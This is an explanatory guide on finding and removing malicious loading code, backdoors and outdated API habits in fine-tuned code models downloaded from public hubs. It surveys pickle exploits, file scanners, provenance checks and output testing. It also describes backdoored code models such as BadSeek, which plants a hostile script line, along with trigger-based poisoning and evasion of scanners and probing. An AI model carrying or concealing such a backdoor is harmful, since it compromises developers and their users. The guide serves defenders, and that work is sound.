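# Hidden malicious or outdated content in fine-tuned code models from public hubs: finding it and removing it

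## What a fine-tuned code model can carry

A code model is a large language model that writes, completes and edits source code. Some run only on their makers' servers. Others have open weights, which means the maker publishes the model and anyone can copy it, run it on their own machine and change it. People who change one often upload the result to a model hub, a public site where anyone can post and download models. Hugging Face is the largest of these. A developer who wants a small model for one job, such as writing database code for a certain web framework, may well find several there, most of them from accounts she has never heard of.

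*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports around 2.1 million models on Hugging Face as of January 2026. That figure was probably already some months old, since a crawl on 28 February for *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found 2,669,509 public repositories, about 1.94 million of them from before September 2025. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) later counted 2,942,466 in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, and only 97,940 of those had more than 100 downloads. For nearly all models on the hub, a developer therefore cannot count on many other people having tried them first.

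### What is in the download

Most of a download is weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes. The download also includes a configuration file, usually `config.json`, which holds the number of layers, the size of the vocabulary and other dimensions. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) explains that Transformers, the most common loading library, needs this file to build the empty network before it can fill in the weights. The tokenizer files contain the rules for cutting text into the numbered pieces the network operates on. A README, which Hugging Face calls the model card, describes the model in the uploader's words.

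Some repositories also include Python scripts, because a new network design may need code that the standard library lacks. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 per cent. If the user turns on an option to trust the remote author, these scripts run while the model loads, with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

Often the download contains only the changes to an existing model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. LoRA does this with less computation by keeping the base weights frozen and training only a pair of thin matrices for each large weight matrix it changes. The product of the pair is the change to the large matrix. For a weight matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, about 16.8 million numbers, a LoRA of rank 8 (the length of the short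 side of each thin matrix) stores 65,536 numbers. The uploader can share these small matrices alone, as a LoRA adapter. One example in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* has weights of 6.3 megabytes.

An adapter works only with its base model, so its configuration file gives the base model's name, and the loading library fetches that model too. The file also has a field for the base model's exact version. This field is empty in both sample files in Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*. When it is empty, the library fetches whatever version is currently available under that name.

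### From the base model to the editor

Several people can modify a model before a developer uses it, as in this invented example. A well-known laboratory publishes Alder, a code model with seven billion weights. A user called tern42 fine-tunes it on 20,000 examples of Python web code and uploads a LoRA adapter. Another user merges that adapter and a second one, for writing tests, into Alder and uploads the full model as Alder-Web. A third user compresses Alder-Web to fit on a laptop and uploads that version. Mira, a developer at a small company, picks the compressed version because her machine can run it. She connects it to her code editor and accepts its suggestions dozens of times a day.

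The laboratory trained Alder on public code up to some date, so the model had already picked up that code's mistakes and habits before tern42 fine-tuned it. The fine-tune then adds whatever its 20,000 examples teach. If tern42 included harmful examples so that the model would learn from them, that is poisoning. He could also unknowingly pass on poisoned material if he gathered his examples from public websites, because the people who wrote those pages influenced what the model learned.

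The merge is plain arithmetic. Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* gives the formula as

W_merged = W_base + (alpha / rank) × B × A

where A and B are the thin matrices and alpha is a scaling factor that the fine-tuner chose. Alder-Web therefore behaves as Alder did with both adapters switched on, but the adapters no longer exist as separate files, and Hugging Face warns that the user cannot unmerge them. Someone with an exact copy of Alder can still subtract it from Alder-Web. What she gets back is the sum of the two adapters, with no label for which part came from whom.

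Compression here means quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks Mira's file from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5, but the rounding makes any later subtraction of weights less precise. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to put quantized versions in a separate repository and link them to the original through a metadata field. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, uploaders can write this field themselves, so the model it names may not be the one they started from.

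An attacker can also add or swap files when uploading a model, without training anything. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) list altered tokenizers and unsafe loading code among the risks of the packaging stage, alongside tampered weights and malicious adapters. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a harmless model, changes its scripts and presents the copy as an improved version, and another who takes over a respected maintainer's account and changes the files there. An attacker can also replace a file during download or in the user's local cache. So even if Mira chose a safe model in March, she could load different files in April.

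Real chains are mostly shorter than this one, though some are far longer. Among the 109,211 models in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications (2025)*, most had been fine-tuned no more than twice, but the longest chain ran to 40. Of the base models, 42.8 per cent were themselves fine-tuned from others. Many chains are also hard to trace. Ajibode and colleagues looked at 317,133 language models and found more than half of the licence and derivation-method fields empty. When they filled the gaps with a classifier's best guesses, the number of chains whose methods they could trace rose from 31,795 to 131,788.

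Warnings on the hub do not stop a model from spreading. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, tracked 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public database had flagged for unsafe files or suspicious network designs. They found 3,757 of them in the source code of at least one public project, along with 419 fine-tuned descendants and more than 1,200 deployed applications. A flag warns of risk but does not prove malice, so these numbers measure exposure rather than attacks.

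Companies also build on models made by others. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the code editor Cursor based its model Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Cursor's developer, Anysphere, was one of three companies, with Airbnb and DoorDash, that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined for a joint report in November. The two Republican chairmen are arguing for a policy, and they are worried about dependence on China rather than a stranger's hidden additions. But their point about tracing a model's origin applies to any open model, which can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed" and end up inside products that do not disclose where it came from.

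Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, a news story for The Record, relays the report's warning that removing such models would take several years and billions of dollars. In their foreword, the chairmen link effort on that scale to earlier foreign technology such as Huawei's network equipment, for which Congress had to fund a $5 billion replacement programme. For products built on an adapted model, they write that replacement "can take months of work". Months is probably the better guide for a single company, provided that it knows where the model is running.

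### Three kinds of content

A fine-tuned code model from a public hub could contain harmful code in its files, or it could have learned to write harmful code or use outdated libraries. People call all three "malicious models", but they have different causes and need different checks.

Code that runs when the file is opened is ordinary malware distributed with a model. It can sit in the accompanying scripts and, with some older file formats, inside the weight file itself. Somebody nearly always puts it there on purpose, although Siddiq and colleagues point out that careless authors also publish scripts with weaknesses that others can exploit. The code runs when the model is loaded, before the model generates any output, and can steal passwords or give an outsider control of the machine. Finding it requires a check that reads the files, which can be done without running the model. Researchers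 at Microsoft call conventional malware scanning the first line of defence against this threat, which they treat as strictly separate from tampering with weights.

A learned tendency to write harmful code is stored in the weights as numbers, so a malware scanner won't detect it. In certain places, the model is likely to write a line that skips a security check, for example. Loading the model does no damage, but running a program that contains such a line can. That may happen weeks later on a customer's server, or within seconds if the editor runs the model's code automatically. To detect the tendency, a defender has to prompt the model and inspect what it writes, or examine the weights for traces of the training that caused it.

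An attacker who plants the tendency can make it a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be a word or phrase, or a context such as a particular company's library in the open file. Microsoft describes detection as inherently hard because a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions. The same harmful line can also have an innocent origin. If tern42's examples included old tutorials that build database queries by joining strings together, the model will suggest queries that an intruder can hijack. Mira cannot tell from one bad suggestion whether it was planted, and the damage would be the same either way. However, an accidental flaw turns up in ordinary tests about as often as in ordinary use, whereas an attacker has every reason to keep a backdoor from appearing in tests.

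Outdated library calls are the least sinister of the three and perhaps the most common. A deprecated API is a library function that the maintainers have replaced and may remove, and the replacement API is the function they recommend instead. For example, the maintainers of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, deprecated `DataFrame.append` in version 1.4 in favor of `concat` and removed it in version 2.0. A model trained mostly on older code will keep suggesting `append`. Almost always nobody is to blame, because the model's weights stay fixed after training while the library keeps changing. A model can therefore pass a test in spring and fail an updated version of it in autumn.

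When a model suggests deprecated functions, the usual harm is an error message when the program runs against a newer version of the library. A less obvious harm is that a developer may keep the old version installed to make the suggested code work, and so miss later security fixes. The way to check for this is to compare the model's suggestions with the maintainers' lists of deprecated functions. Scanning the model's files does not help, and comparing the model with its base model seldom does, because the base model usually makes the same suggestions.

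Removing harmful loading code means deleting or replacing a file, but neither kind of learned content has its own file. Mira can drop the model, or someone can train it again on better examples or try unlearning, which means changing the trained weights so that the model no longer shows a particular behaviour, without retraining from scratch.

### What the defender has to work with

Which checks are possible depends on what the person doing them has in hand. Three levels of access cover most situations.

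| Level of access | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The files alone | Scan scripts and weight files for code; run the model and examine its output; search the weights for unusual patterns with nothing to compare them to |
| The files and a trusted base model | Subtract the base weights to isolate what fine-tuning changed; give both models the same prompts and look for differences |
| The files and the training data | Read the examples themselves and look for poisoned, insecure or outdated code |

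Like nearly everyone who downloads a model from a stranger, Mira has only the files. To compare them with a trusted base model, she needs to know which model tern42 started from, get that exact version, and have some reason to trust it. Trust here means confidence that nobody planted anything in the base. The base may still write insecure code and call outdated functions, and a comparison will miss any problems both models share. With a LoRA adapter, part of the comparison is already done because the download contains only the changes to the base. Alder-Web is compressed, so she would be comparing a copy with rounded weights against the original.

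Training data is much harder to obtain. Erfan and colleagues found that 38,542 of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 39 per cent, had a declared dataset. In an earlier count of 159,000 models, cited in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), the share was 14 per cent. Even these shares overstate how much is known about the training data, because a declaration is only a name that the uploader supplies. It may refer to a large public collection and leave out the 20,000 examples that matter.

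The levels also do not always build on one another. A company that fine-tunes Alder itself has every example it used, so it is in the best position to audit its own fine-tuning. But like Mira, it has only the files to audit what the laboratory put into Alder earlier.

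## Checking the files and their origin before loading

Before Mira loads a model, she can start by checking the size of its weight file. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes a repository, uploaded to Hugging Face in March, that was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights. Its weight file was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained a command that would have given an outsider control of any computer that loaded it. After three days, the repository had 108 downloads and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Multiplying the number of weights by the bytes per weight and comparing the result with the file's actual size would have exposed it. Most attackers are probably less careless, and which checks Mira needs for their files depends first on the file format.

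### Why opening a weight file can run code

Python programs often save data with the built-in pickle module. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building neural networks. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order as it loads the file. Most of the instructions do routine work, such as creating a list and filling it. Others import a function from any library on the machine and call it with arguments from the file.

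Harmless models need these calls too, because loading a block of weights means calling a function to create it. But the same instructions can call a function that runs a command on the computer, and that command runs while the file is still opening, before the program has any weights to use. LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, quotes the advice in Python's documentation: "Only unpickle data you trust."

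Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid the problem. A safetensors file has a header, which lists the name, number type and shape of each block of weights, followed by the numbers. It leaves out the instructions and Python objects that a pickle file can hold, as well as the design of the network, which the loading library takes from the configuration file. Hugging Face reports that the security company Trail of Bits audited the format in a joint project with the research group EleutherAI and the company Stability AI. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* adds that the files load around 100 times faster than pickle files on an ordinary processor.

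In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted 15 model file formats by whether an attacker can put code into them. Pickle and four similar Python formats let any code run. Four TensorFlow and Keras formats can carry code under some conditions. The researchers knew of no way to put code into the other six, which include safetensors and GGUF, a common format for compressed models that run on laptops.

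One of those six ratings now looks too generous. Zhao and colleagues rated the file formats of NumPy, a Python library for arrays of numbers, safe, but Ali and Case found four malicious NumPy files on Hugging Face in 2026. A NumPy file can contain pickled objects, and NumPy loads them if the calling program allows it, so a format's rating holds only for a particular way of loading it.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about tools that advertise safe loading in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They found six previously unknown flaws in tools that rebuild a whole model from a single file, each of which let the file run an attacker's code. Some were in Keras's "safe mode", even though the Keras format describes the model in JSON, a plain text format for data. They also surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that security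 wording in a tool's name or documentation made users trust it too much. Safetensors gives an attacker less to exploit because it holds only weights, but Mira should still keep her loading library up to date.

PyTorch can also open pickle files in a restricted mode, set with `weights_only=True`, which accepts only weights and simple data types and blocks any other imports. Restrictions like this can block harmless models. PickleBall, a research tool that works out which functions each library's models legitimately need, still blocked 51 of 252 harmless models in its own evaluation.

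Model publishers still use pickle. In 2024 more than half of the models that Zhao and colleagues examined used it or a closely related format. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle files in 929 (9.3 per cent) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. The two samples differ too much to measure a decline, but a developer choosing among recent popular models can usually avoid pickle. Using the format is not a sign of bad intent, since OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM published some of the pickle files in the *DITTO* sample.

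### Allowing a repository's own scripts

Choosing safetensors does not help if the repository also contains scripts and Mira lets them run. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` in the Transformers library allows this, and the scripts then run with her permissions. Text-generation models are the most likely to need this setting. They made up 64.4 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code in the study by Siddiq and colleagues.

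Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from five hubs and found that 67,009 of them could run during loading. They then ran several code analysers on the files. Bandit, which looks for insecure habits in Python code, flagged 7.7 per cent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78 per cent of its reports concerned `assert`, which is rarely dangerous. YARA, which matches files against known malware patterns, had hits in 7 per cent, but most were for the signature of a 3D graphics format. Such results can help a reader find suspicious lines, but they do not establish whether a repository is safe.

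Siddiq and colleagues ran four model-file scanners on the same repositories and got no findings in the code that runs at loading, because these tools mainly inspect weight files. A reassuring label next to a weight file on the hub is therefore little evidence that the scripts beside it are safe, and Mira has to read those herself. Code that defines a neural network consists almost entirely of arithmetic on blocks of numbers, so she should be suspicious of a network request, a shell command or a long encoded string. Better still, she can choose a model whose design Transformers already supports and leave off the option to run the repository's own code.

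In forum posts and bug reports, Siddiq and colleagues found developers who wrongly thought the option only allowed the library to read the model's metadata, and others who confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model. These are separate settings, and Mira needs both. If she doesn't fix the version, the uploader can replace scripts she has already approved.

### Scanning pickle files without running them

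A static scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and compares the functions the file would import with a list. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, looks for functions on a list of dangerous ones. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, accepts only functions on a list of safe ones. It can also apply such a list while a program is loading a file and block every other import (Trail of Bits, *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, 2025). PickleScan uses both kinds of list. Hugging Face runs it on uploaded files and displays the imports on the model's page.

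An earlier project showed that a function's name is often weak evidence. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues ran MalHug for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug turned the instructions in a model file back into readable code and extracted the suspicious parts. It then checked whether data flowed from a sensitive source, such as the machine's login name, to a dangerous destination, such as a network connection. It also searched for known malicious patterns.

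MalHug covered 705,991 models and found 91 malicious ones, as well as 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. Zhao and colleagues had no good collection of known malicious files to test it on, so they could not say how many it missed. Some of the code it found turned out to be researchers' demonstrations. The Python function `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name, appeared 3,775 times in the models. Hugging Face labels it unsafe, but Zhao and colleagues found no malicious use of it.

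DITTO, a scanner that Qin and colleagues presented in October 2026, was designed for cases like this one. It passes the file to the ordinary loading library, which finds the pickle instructions inside whatever archive contains them. DITTO intercepts the instructions before they run and simulates them. Wherever the file would import, call or change something sensitive, the simulation inserts a placeholder and records what happens to it. DITTO then discards the routine steps, which cuts the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. Finally, a large language model checks whether the remaining steps fit the normal process of rebuilding a model.

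Only two of the 258 steps in one malicious file were relevant. One imported `eval`, a function that executes text as code, and the other called it with text supplied by the attacker. By contrast, YOLO11, a popular image-recognition model, uses `getattr` to fetch a method from one of its own layers. ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged YOLO11, but DITTO correctly passed it.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. It caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of the harmless ones, averaged over three runs. It took 4.2 seconds per file, compared with about 0.2 seconds for the older scanners. The test somewhat favoured DITTO, because 715 of the 1,051 files came from the study of older scanners' failures that had guided its design.

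DITTO's verdict also depends on which language model it uses. The default was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model. When Qin and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those files were simple demonstrations, such as one that prints a message, but they did run commands. With Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. In 7 of the 20 false alarms across the three runs, the language model described the file as harmless in its reasoning and then labelled it malicious. DITTO keeps the record of steps, so a person can check an odd verdict.

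### Watching a model while it runs

ModelShield, which Ali and Case presented in November 2026, identifies a model file's format, generates a suitable input, and loads and runs the model in a separate process. Meanwhile, it records the process's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network.

A single load can produce thousands of these calls, most of them from the machine learning library. ModelShield therefore labels each call with the loading or running step that caused it, and carries that label over to any processes the model starts. It then compares the sequences of calls with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. For example, it raises an alarm if a model reads a password file and then sends a similar amount of data to an outside address, but not if the model only reads the file.

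Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 252 harmless and 84 malicious files that came with PickleBall. It raised no false alarms but caught only 47 of the malicious files. Of the 37 it missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and most of those only printed a message. Another nine could not run properly on the test machine, either because a package was missing or because they were written for Windows. Four were broken, and one was in the malicious group by mistake. After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield caught 52.

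| Tool | Malicious files missed, Qin and colleagues | Harmless files flagged, Qin and colleagues | Malicious files missed, Ali and Case | Harmless files flagged, Ali and Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 8.4% | 4.9% | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| PickleScan | 0% | 28.7% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| Fickling | 1.2% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 100% |
| DITTO | 0% | 0.7% | not tested | not tested |
| ModelShield | not tested | not tested | 44.0% | 0% |

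The rates from Qin and colleagues cover only the files that each tool could read. ModelScan read 79 per cent of the files and DITTO read all of them. The two test sets also overlap heavily, since 83 of the 92 malicious files in the DITTO test came from PickleBall's collection. Fickling's two miss rates, 1.2 and 97.6 per cent, must therefore result from differences in the version or in how the researchers ran it. Ali and Case report that Fickling could not read PyTorch's archive files.

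The overlap also explains most of the gap between DITTO and ModelShield. DITTO classifies a file that runs a command to print a message as malicious, while ModelShield ignores it because the command does no harm. DITTO's rule suits Mira better, because a code model has no reason to run commands while its weights load. ModelShield's approach is more useful for files built to evade static scanners. It caught all 29 published examples that Ali and Case tried, and no static scanner caught them all.

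Between 25 March and 5 May 2026, Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 newly uploaded models: 105,000 from Hugging Face and the rest from ModelScope and Kaggle. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. They classed two of these as real malware: the 10-kilobyte file and a supposed LoRA adapter that collected information about the machine and sent it to an outside server. PickleScan detected 56 per cent of the 41. This comparison probably favours ModelShield, because the 41 include only models that ModelShield itself found.

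In a fairer check on 10,000 of the models, the static scanners together flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious. The scanners therefore flagged about 70 models for each malicious one, which is a heavy burden for a hub that has to review every alert. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8. DITTO would produce at most about 70 false alerts on the same 10,000 models if its false-alarm rate held for uploads in general.

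Mira's position is easier than the hub's because she is choosing one model among many. If a scanner wrongly flags a file, she loses little more than the time it takes to find a safetensors version, but if it misses an attack, her company's passwords could be stolen. A static scanner that flags too much is therefore a reasonable first check for her. If she needs a flagged file, she can have DITTO or a person examine how the file uses the suspicious function.

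She should also distinguish files that passed a scan from files with no valid scan result. Qin and colleagues found 685 pickle files of the second kind on Hugging Face, about 7 per cent of the pickle files in their sample. They inspected all of them by hand and found no malicious code. They also inspected the 21 files that the hub had labelled unsafe and found those harmless too. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page likewise notes, about one of its partners' scans, that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

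### What the origin of a file proves

Scanning a file does not show who made it or whether it has changed since Mira last checked it. To detect changes, she can use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single byte produces a different hash, so if Mira saves the hashes of the files she inspected in March, she can confirm in April that she still has the same ones. Hugging Face also gives every saved state of a repository, called a commit, its own identifier, and the loading library can fetch exactly that state. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hugging Face's documentation recommends fixing the version this way and reviewing the repository's code, but the hub does not enforce either. A matching hash proves only that a file is unchanged, so a file that was already harmful in March would still match in April.

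A cryptographic signature links content to its publisher. The publisher signs the content with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that somebody who held the private key approved exactly this content. Hugging Face supports signatures on commits and advises users to rely on them. They are a good defence against an attacker who takes over a respected maintainer's account but lacks the signing key, provided users notice when the signature is missing.

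A signature does not show what the model learned. An uploader such as tern42 can sign a poisoned adapter, perhaps without knowing that it is poisoned. If Mira has never heard of tern42, she can conclude from a valid signature only that the same unknown person published this version and the last one. According to Siddiq and colleagues, the hub's verified badges likewise confirm an organisation's identity and do not mean that anyone has audited its models.

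Uploaders write base-model tags themselves, so the tags don't prove a model's origin, but they help find its descendants when someone raises an alarm about a base model. Nguyen and colleagues used them to trace 419 fine-tuned models to 136 of the models that Protect AI's database had flagged. People had downloaded these descendants 22,963 times, and only 43 of the descendants were themselves flagged.

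One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 descendants. Only four had moved to safetensors, and the hub had not scanned most of the 24. So if someone had flagged Alder, Alder-Web could still be unsafe even without a warning of its own. Mira has to follow the tags upwards and check each model on the way, but she can't trace past a model whose uploader left out the tag.

A detailed model card at least gives Mira claims about the training and the known weaknesses that she can test. A bill of materials for AI lists the base model, datasets, software and licences, with their versions, in a form that programs can read. A company can search its bills of materials to find every product that contains a model with a newly discovered problem. But a bill generated from the hub's metadata has the same gaps as the metadata, which declares no dataset for many models. Nguyen and colleagues consider these documents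 immature as a source of security information. They propose adding vulnerability records that programs can read, so that a warning about a base model would automatically reach the models derived from it.

Siddiq and colleagues compared five model hubs as of October 2025. Only OpenMMLab, a small computer vision hub, had its maintainers review every contribution before publishing it. Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub let people publish models without such a review. Only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning, and none of the five isolated a model's custom code from the rest of the user's computer. A July 2026 copy of Hugging Face's documentation lists scans for malware, pickle files and leaked passwords, two outside scanners and signed commits. Most of these help users who check the results, and most leave them to decide whether to load a model.

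### What developers check in practice

Few users seem to check models before loading them. Nguyen and colleagues found 21,313 mentions of flagged models across 5,040 GitHub projects, and 22.1 per cent of the flagged models were mentioned at least once. The most frequently mentioned model was one that Hugging Face publishes for automated tests, so a mention does not always mean that a product depends on the model.

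To see how developers use these models, Nguyen and colleagues turned 1,156 Python files, excluding tests, into graphs that show how the model's name travels through the program. They used an algorithm to find the most frequent patterns in the graphs, which left 195 after duplicates were removed. None included a check of a hash, a signature or the model's origin. Where a program had a condition before loading, it determined which model to use or whether a copy was already on the disk. A search for frequent patterns could have missed rare checks, but the result shows that checking is not a common habit.

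Of 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that could expose it to the model's particular problem, 553 lacked the relevant protection or had it switched off. In 261 cases, the loading function offered a safeguard for pickle files that the developer had not used, and in another 272 the function had no such safeguard. Separately, 48 places explicitly allowed the repository's own scripts to run.

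Not every flagged model is dangerous. DITTO passed YOLO11, the flagged model with the most descendants in the study (100 direct ones). Nguyen and colleagues analysed the code without running it, so they could not see which models a program actually loads. But the same checks would be missing if the next flagged model were real malware. Most of the remedies take little work. Specifying a commit identifier, setting `weights_only=True` or preferring safetensors takes one line of code.

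Suppose Mira does all of this. Her compressed Alder-Web is a GGUF file with no scripts, the scanners find nothing, the hash matches the one she saved, and the tags lead back to a signed release of Alder. She still doesn't know what kind of code Alder-Web will write, because none of these checks can detect insecure coding patterns, outdated calls or a backdoor in the weights. Nguyen and colleagues left poisoned training data out of their study because the hub's scanners do not cover it. To find out what the model has learned, Mira has to start by loading it and having it write code.

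## Testing whether the model writes malicious or insecure code

Mira loads Alder-Web on a spare machine that holds no passwords or company code and asks it to write programs. Worrying output ranges from ordinary programming mistakes to a line that contacts a stranger's server.

### What harmful output looks like

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of programming mistakes that attackers can exploit. CWE-89, for example, covers database queries that an intruder can hijack, like those in the old tutorials that tern42 might have used. CWE-78 covers the same mistake in commands to the operating system. Code with such a weakness usually works, so a developer who only checks that the program runs won't notice it.

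Generated code can also do harm by including a malicious web address. In November 2024 a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a cryptocurrency token and ran it. The script sent his wallet's private key to an address controlled by thieves, who took about $2,500 within 30 minutes. According to *Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025), the thieves had spread documentation for their fake service across GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites where developers and companies that train models look for code. *Scam2Prompt* then turned known scam pages into normal-sounding programming requests. Four widely used models put a malicious address in 4.24 per cent of the code they generated. The rate for everyday requests is probably much lower, because the test requests were based on scam pages.

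Programs also depend on packages, libraries that developers' tools download from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). Models sometimes write the name of a package that does not exist. An attacker can register that name and upload malicious code for developers to install, an attack called slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers from five recent commercial and open models. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 104 of the made-up names came from all five models. Outsiders registered only about 1 per cent of the made-up names within six months, but at least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

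### BadSeek, a demonstration

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, published in February 2025, describes BadSeek, a copy of Alibaba's open code model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. A programmer altered a small part of its weights to make it write malicious code. When BadSeek writes a web page, it adds a line that loads a script from the programmer's site. Browsers give that script the same access as the rest of the page, so whoever controls that site could read what visitors type into the page. BadSeek otherwise behaves almost exactly like the original. It uses the original's loading code, so a file scanner would find nothing malicious.

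Mira could catch BadSeek with a dozen requests for web pages, because the strange address would appear in its answers but not in the original model's. The programmer warns that a planted line could be much harder to see, such as a package name with one wrong letter, or appear only in a particular type of application. Code review may come too late, since developers usually run new code on their own machines first. Mira could also expose the addition simply by asking BadSeek to repeat its instructions, but an attacker could easily train a model to give an innocent answer.

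### Comparing the model with its base

For a more systematic test, Mira writes 200 requests and doesn't change them once she has seen any answers. Some ask for code where weaknesses often occur, such as a login form, a file upload or a function that stores passwords. The rest come from her own recent work. She sends every request to Alder-Web and to Alder with the same settings. She should first compress Alder the same way as Alder-Web, or she won't know whether a difference comes from the fine-tuning or from the rounding of the weights.

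Models choose their words partly at random, so one request can produce safe code on the first try and unsafe code on the second. To compare the two models, Mira therefore needs many answers and an estimate of how much the results vary by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measures this variation with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If two runs of Alder differ by 4 percentage points, a 4-point gap between Alder and Alder-Web is weak evidence that the models differ.

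A static analyser can check the answers for known weaknesses without running them. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes two common ones. Semgrep matches rules against the syntax of the code. CodeQL stores the code in a database and follows data from one function to the next, so it can detect when text from a web form reaches a database query.

The static analyzers CodeQL and Semgrep both make many mistakes. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers checked 1,080 programs written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, each for one specific weakness, and found it in 39 per cent of them. CodeQL detected only 34 per cent of the vulnerable programs, and a third of its warnings were false. Semgrep detected 54 per cent, but nearly half of its warnings were false. Semgrep rated 60 per cent of all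 the programs secure, close to the reviewers' 61 per cent, but only because its missed vulnerabilities and false warnings roughly cancelled out.

CodeQL can do better when someone tailors its rules to the test. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports using 41 rules, 12 of them specific to the test's scenarios. In a manual review of 40 programs, CodeQL gave one false alarm and missed two vulnerable programs. The sample is small, but it suggests that Mira should choose requests for which she has a good rule, and read some of the answers herself without knowing which model wrote them.

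To check package names, she extracts them from the code and looks each one up in the live registry, without installing anything. A lookup can fail for a real package, because the name in an import statement can differ from the package's name. For example, Python programs import PyYAML as `yaml`. Churilov had to remove 26 names from an earlier list for this reason. A package that is in the registry can still be unsafe. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), half of the suspicious names in one test already existed on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. So she should also check how old the package is, who publishes it and whether the project she had in mind links to it.

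She can list the web addresses in the same way and check them against blocklists, but blocklists are slow to add new sites. Chen and colleagues reported dozens of scam sites that were missing from the databases they started with. An address that appears only in Alder-Web's answers is worth investigating even if no blocklist includes it.

Some weaknesses show up only when the code runs. Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, started with 654 Python files in which the static analysers Semgrep and Bandit had found nothing. A language model proposed possible weaknesses and then tried to exploit them in isolated, disposable containers. It obtained evidence of an exploitable weakness in 95 files, about one in seven. The files came from security test collections, so the share in everyday code is probably lower. The weaknesses that both analysers missed included predictable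 random numbers and password storage that is too easy to crack.

Mira should use the same kind of isolation whenever she runs code from a model she doesn't trust. The container should have no network connection, no passwords and no access to her files. If a program needs the network, she can give it a fake server and record what the program tries to send.

### How many answers she needs

Suppose Alder writes weak code in 10 per cent of its answers and Alder-Web in 20 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of test questions. For yes-or-no results on independent requests, without using the fact that both models answer the same ones, it becomes

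n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The number 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With 10 and 20 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or 196 answers from each model.

Those answers should come from different requests, because answers to the same request tend to resemble one another and so carry less information. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the usual correction, which divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per request and ρ measures how alike they are. If Mira asks 20 requests ten times each and ρ is 0.1, her 200 answers carry only as much information as about 105 independent ones. Using the same requests for both models helps, because a difficult request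 is usually difficult for both. Miller recommends calculating the difference request by request for this reason.

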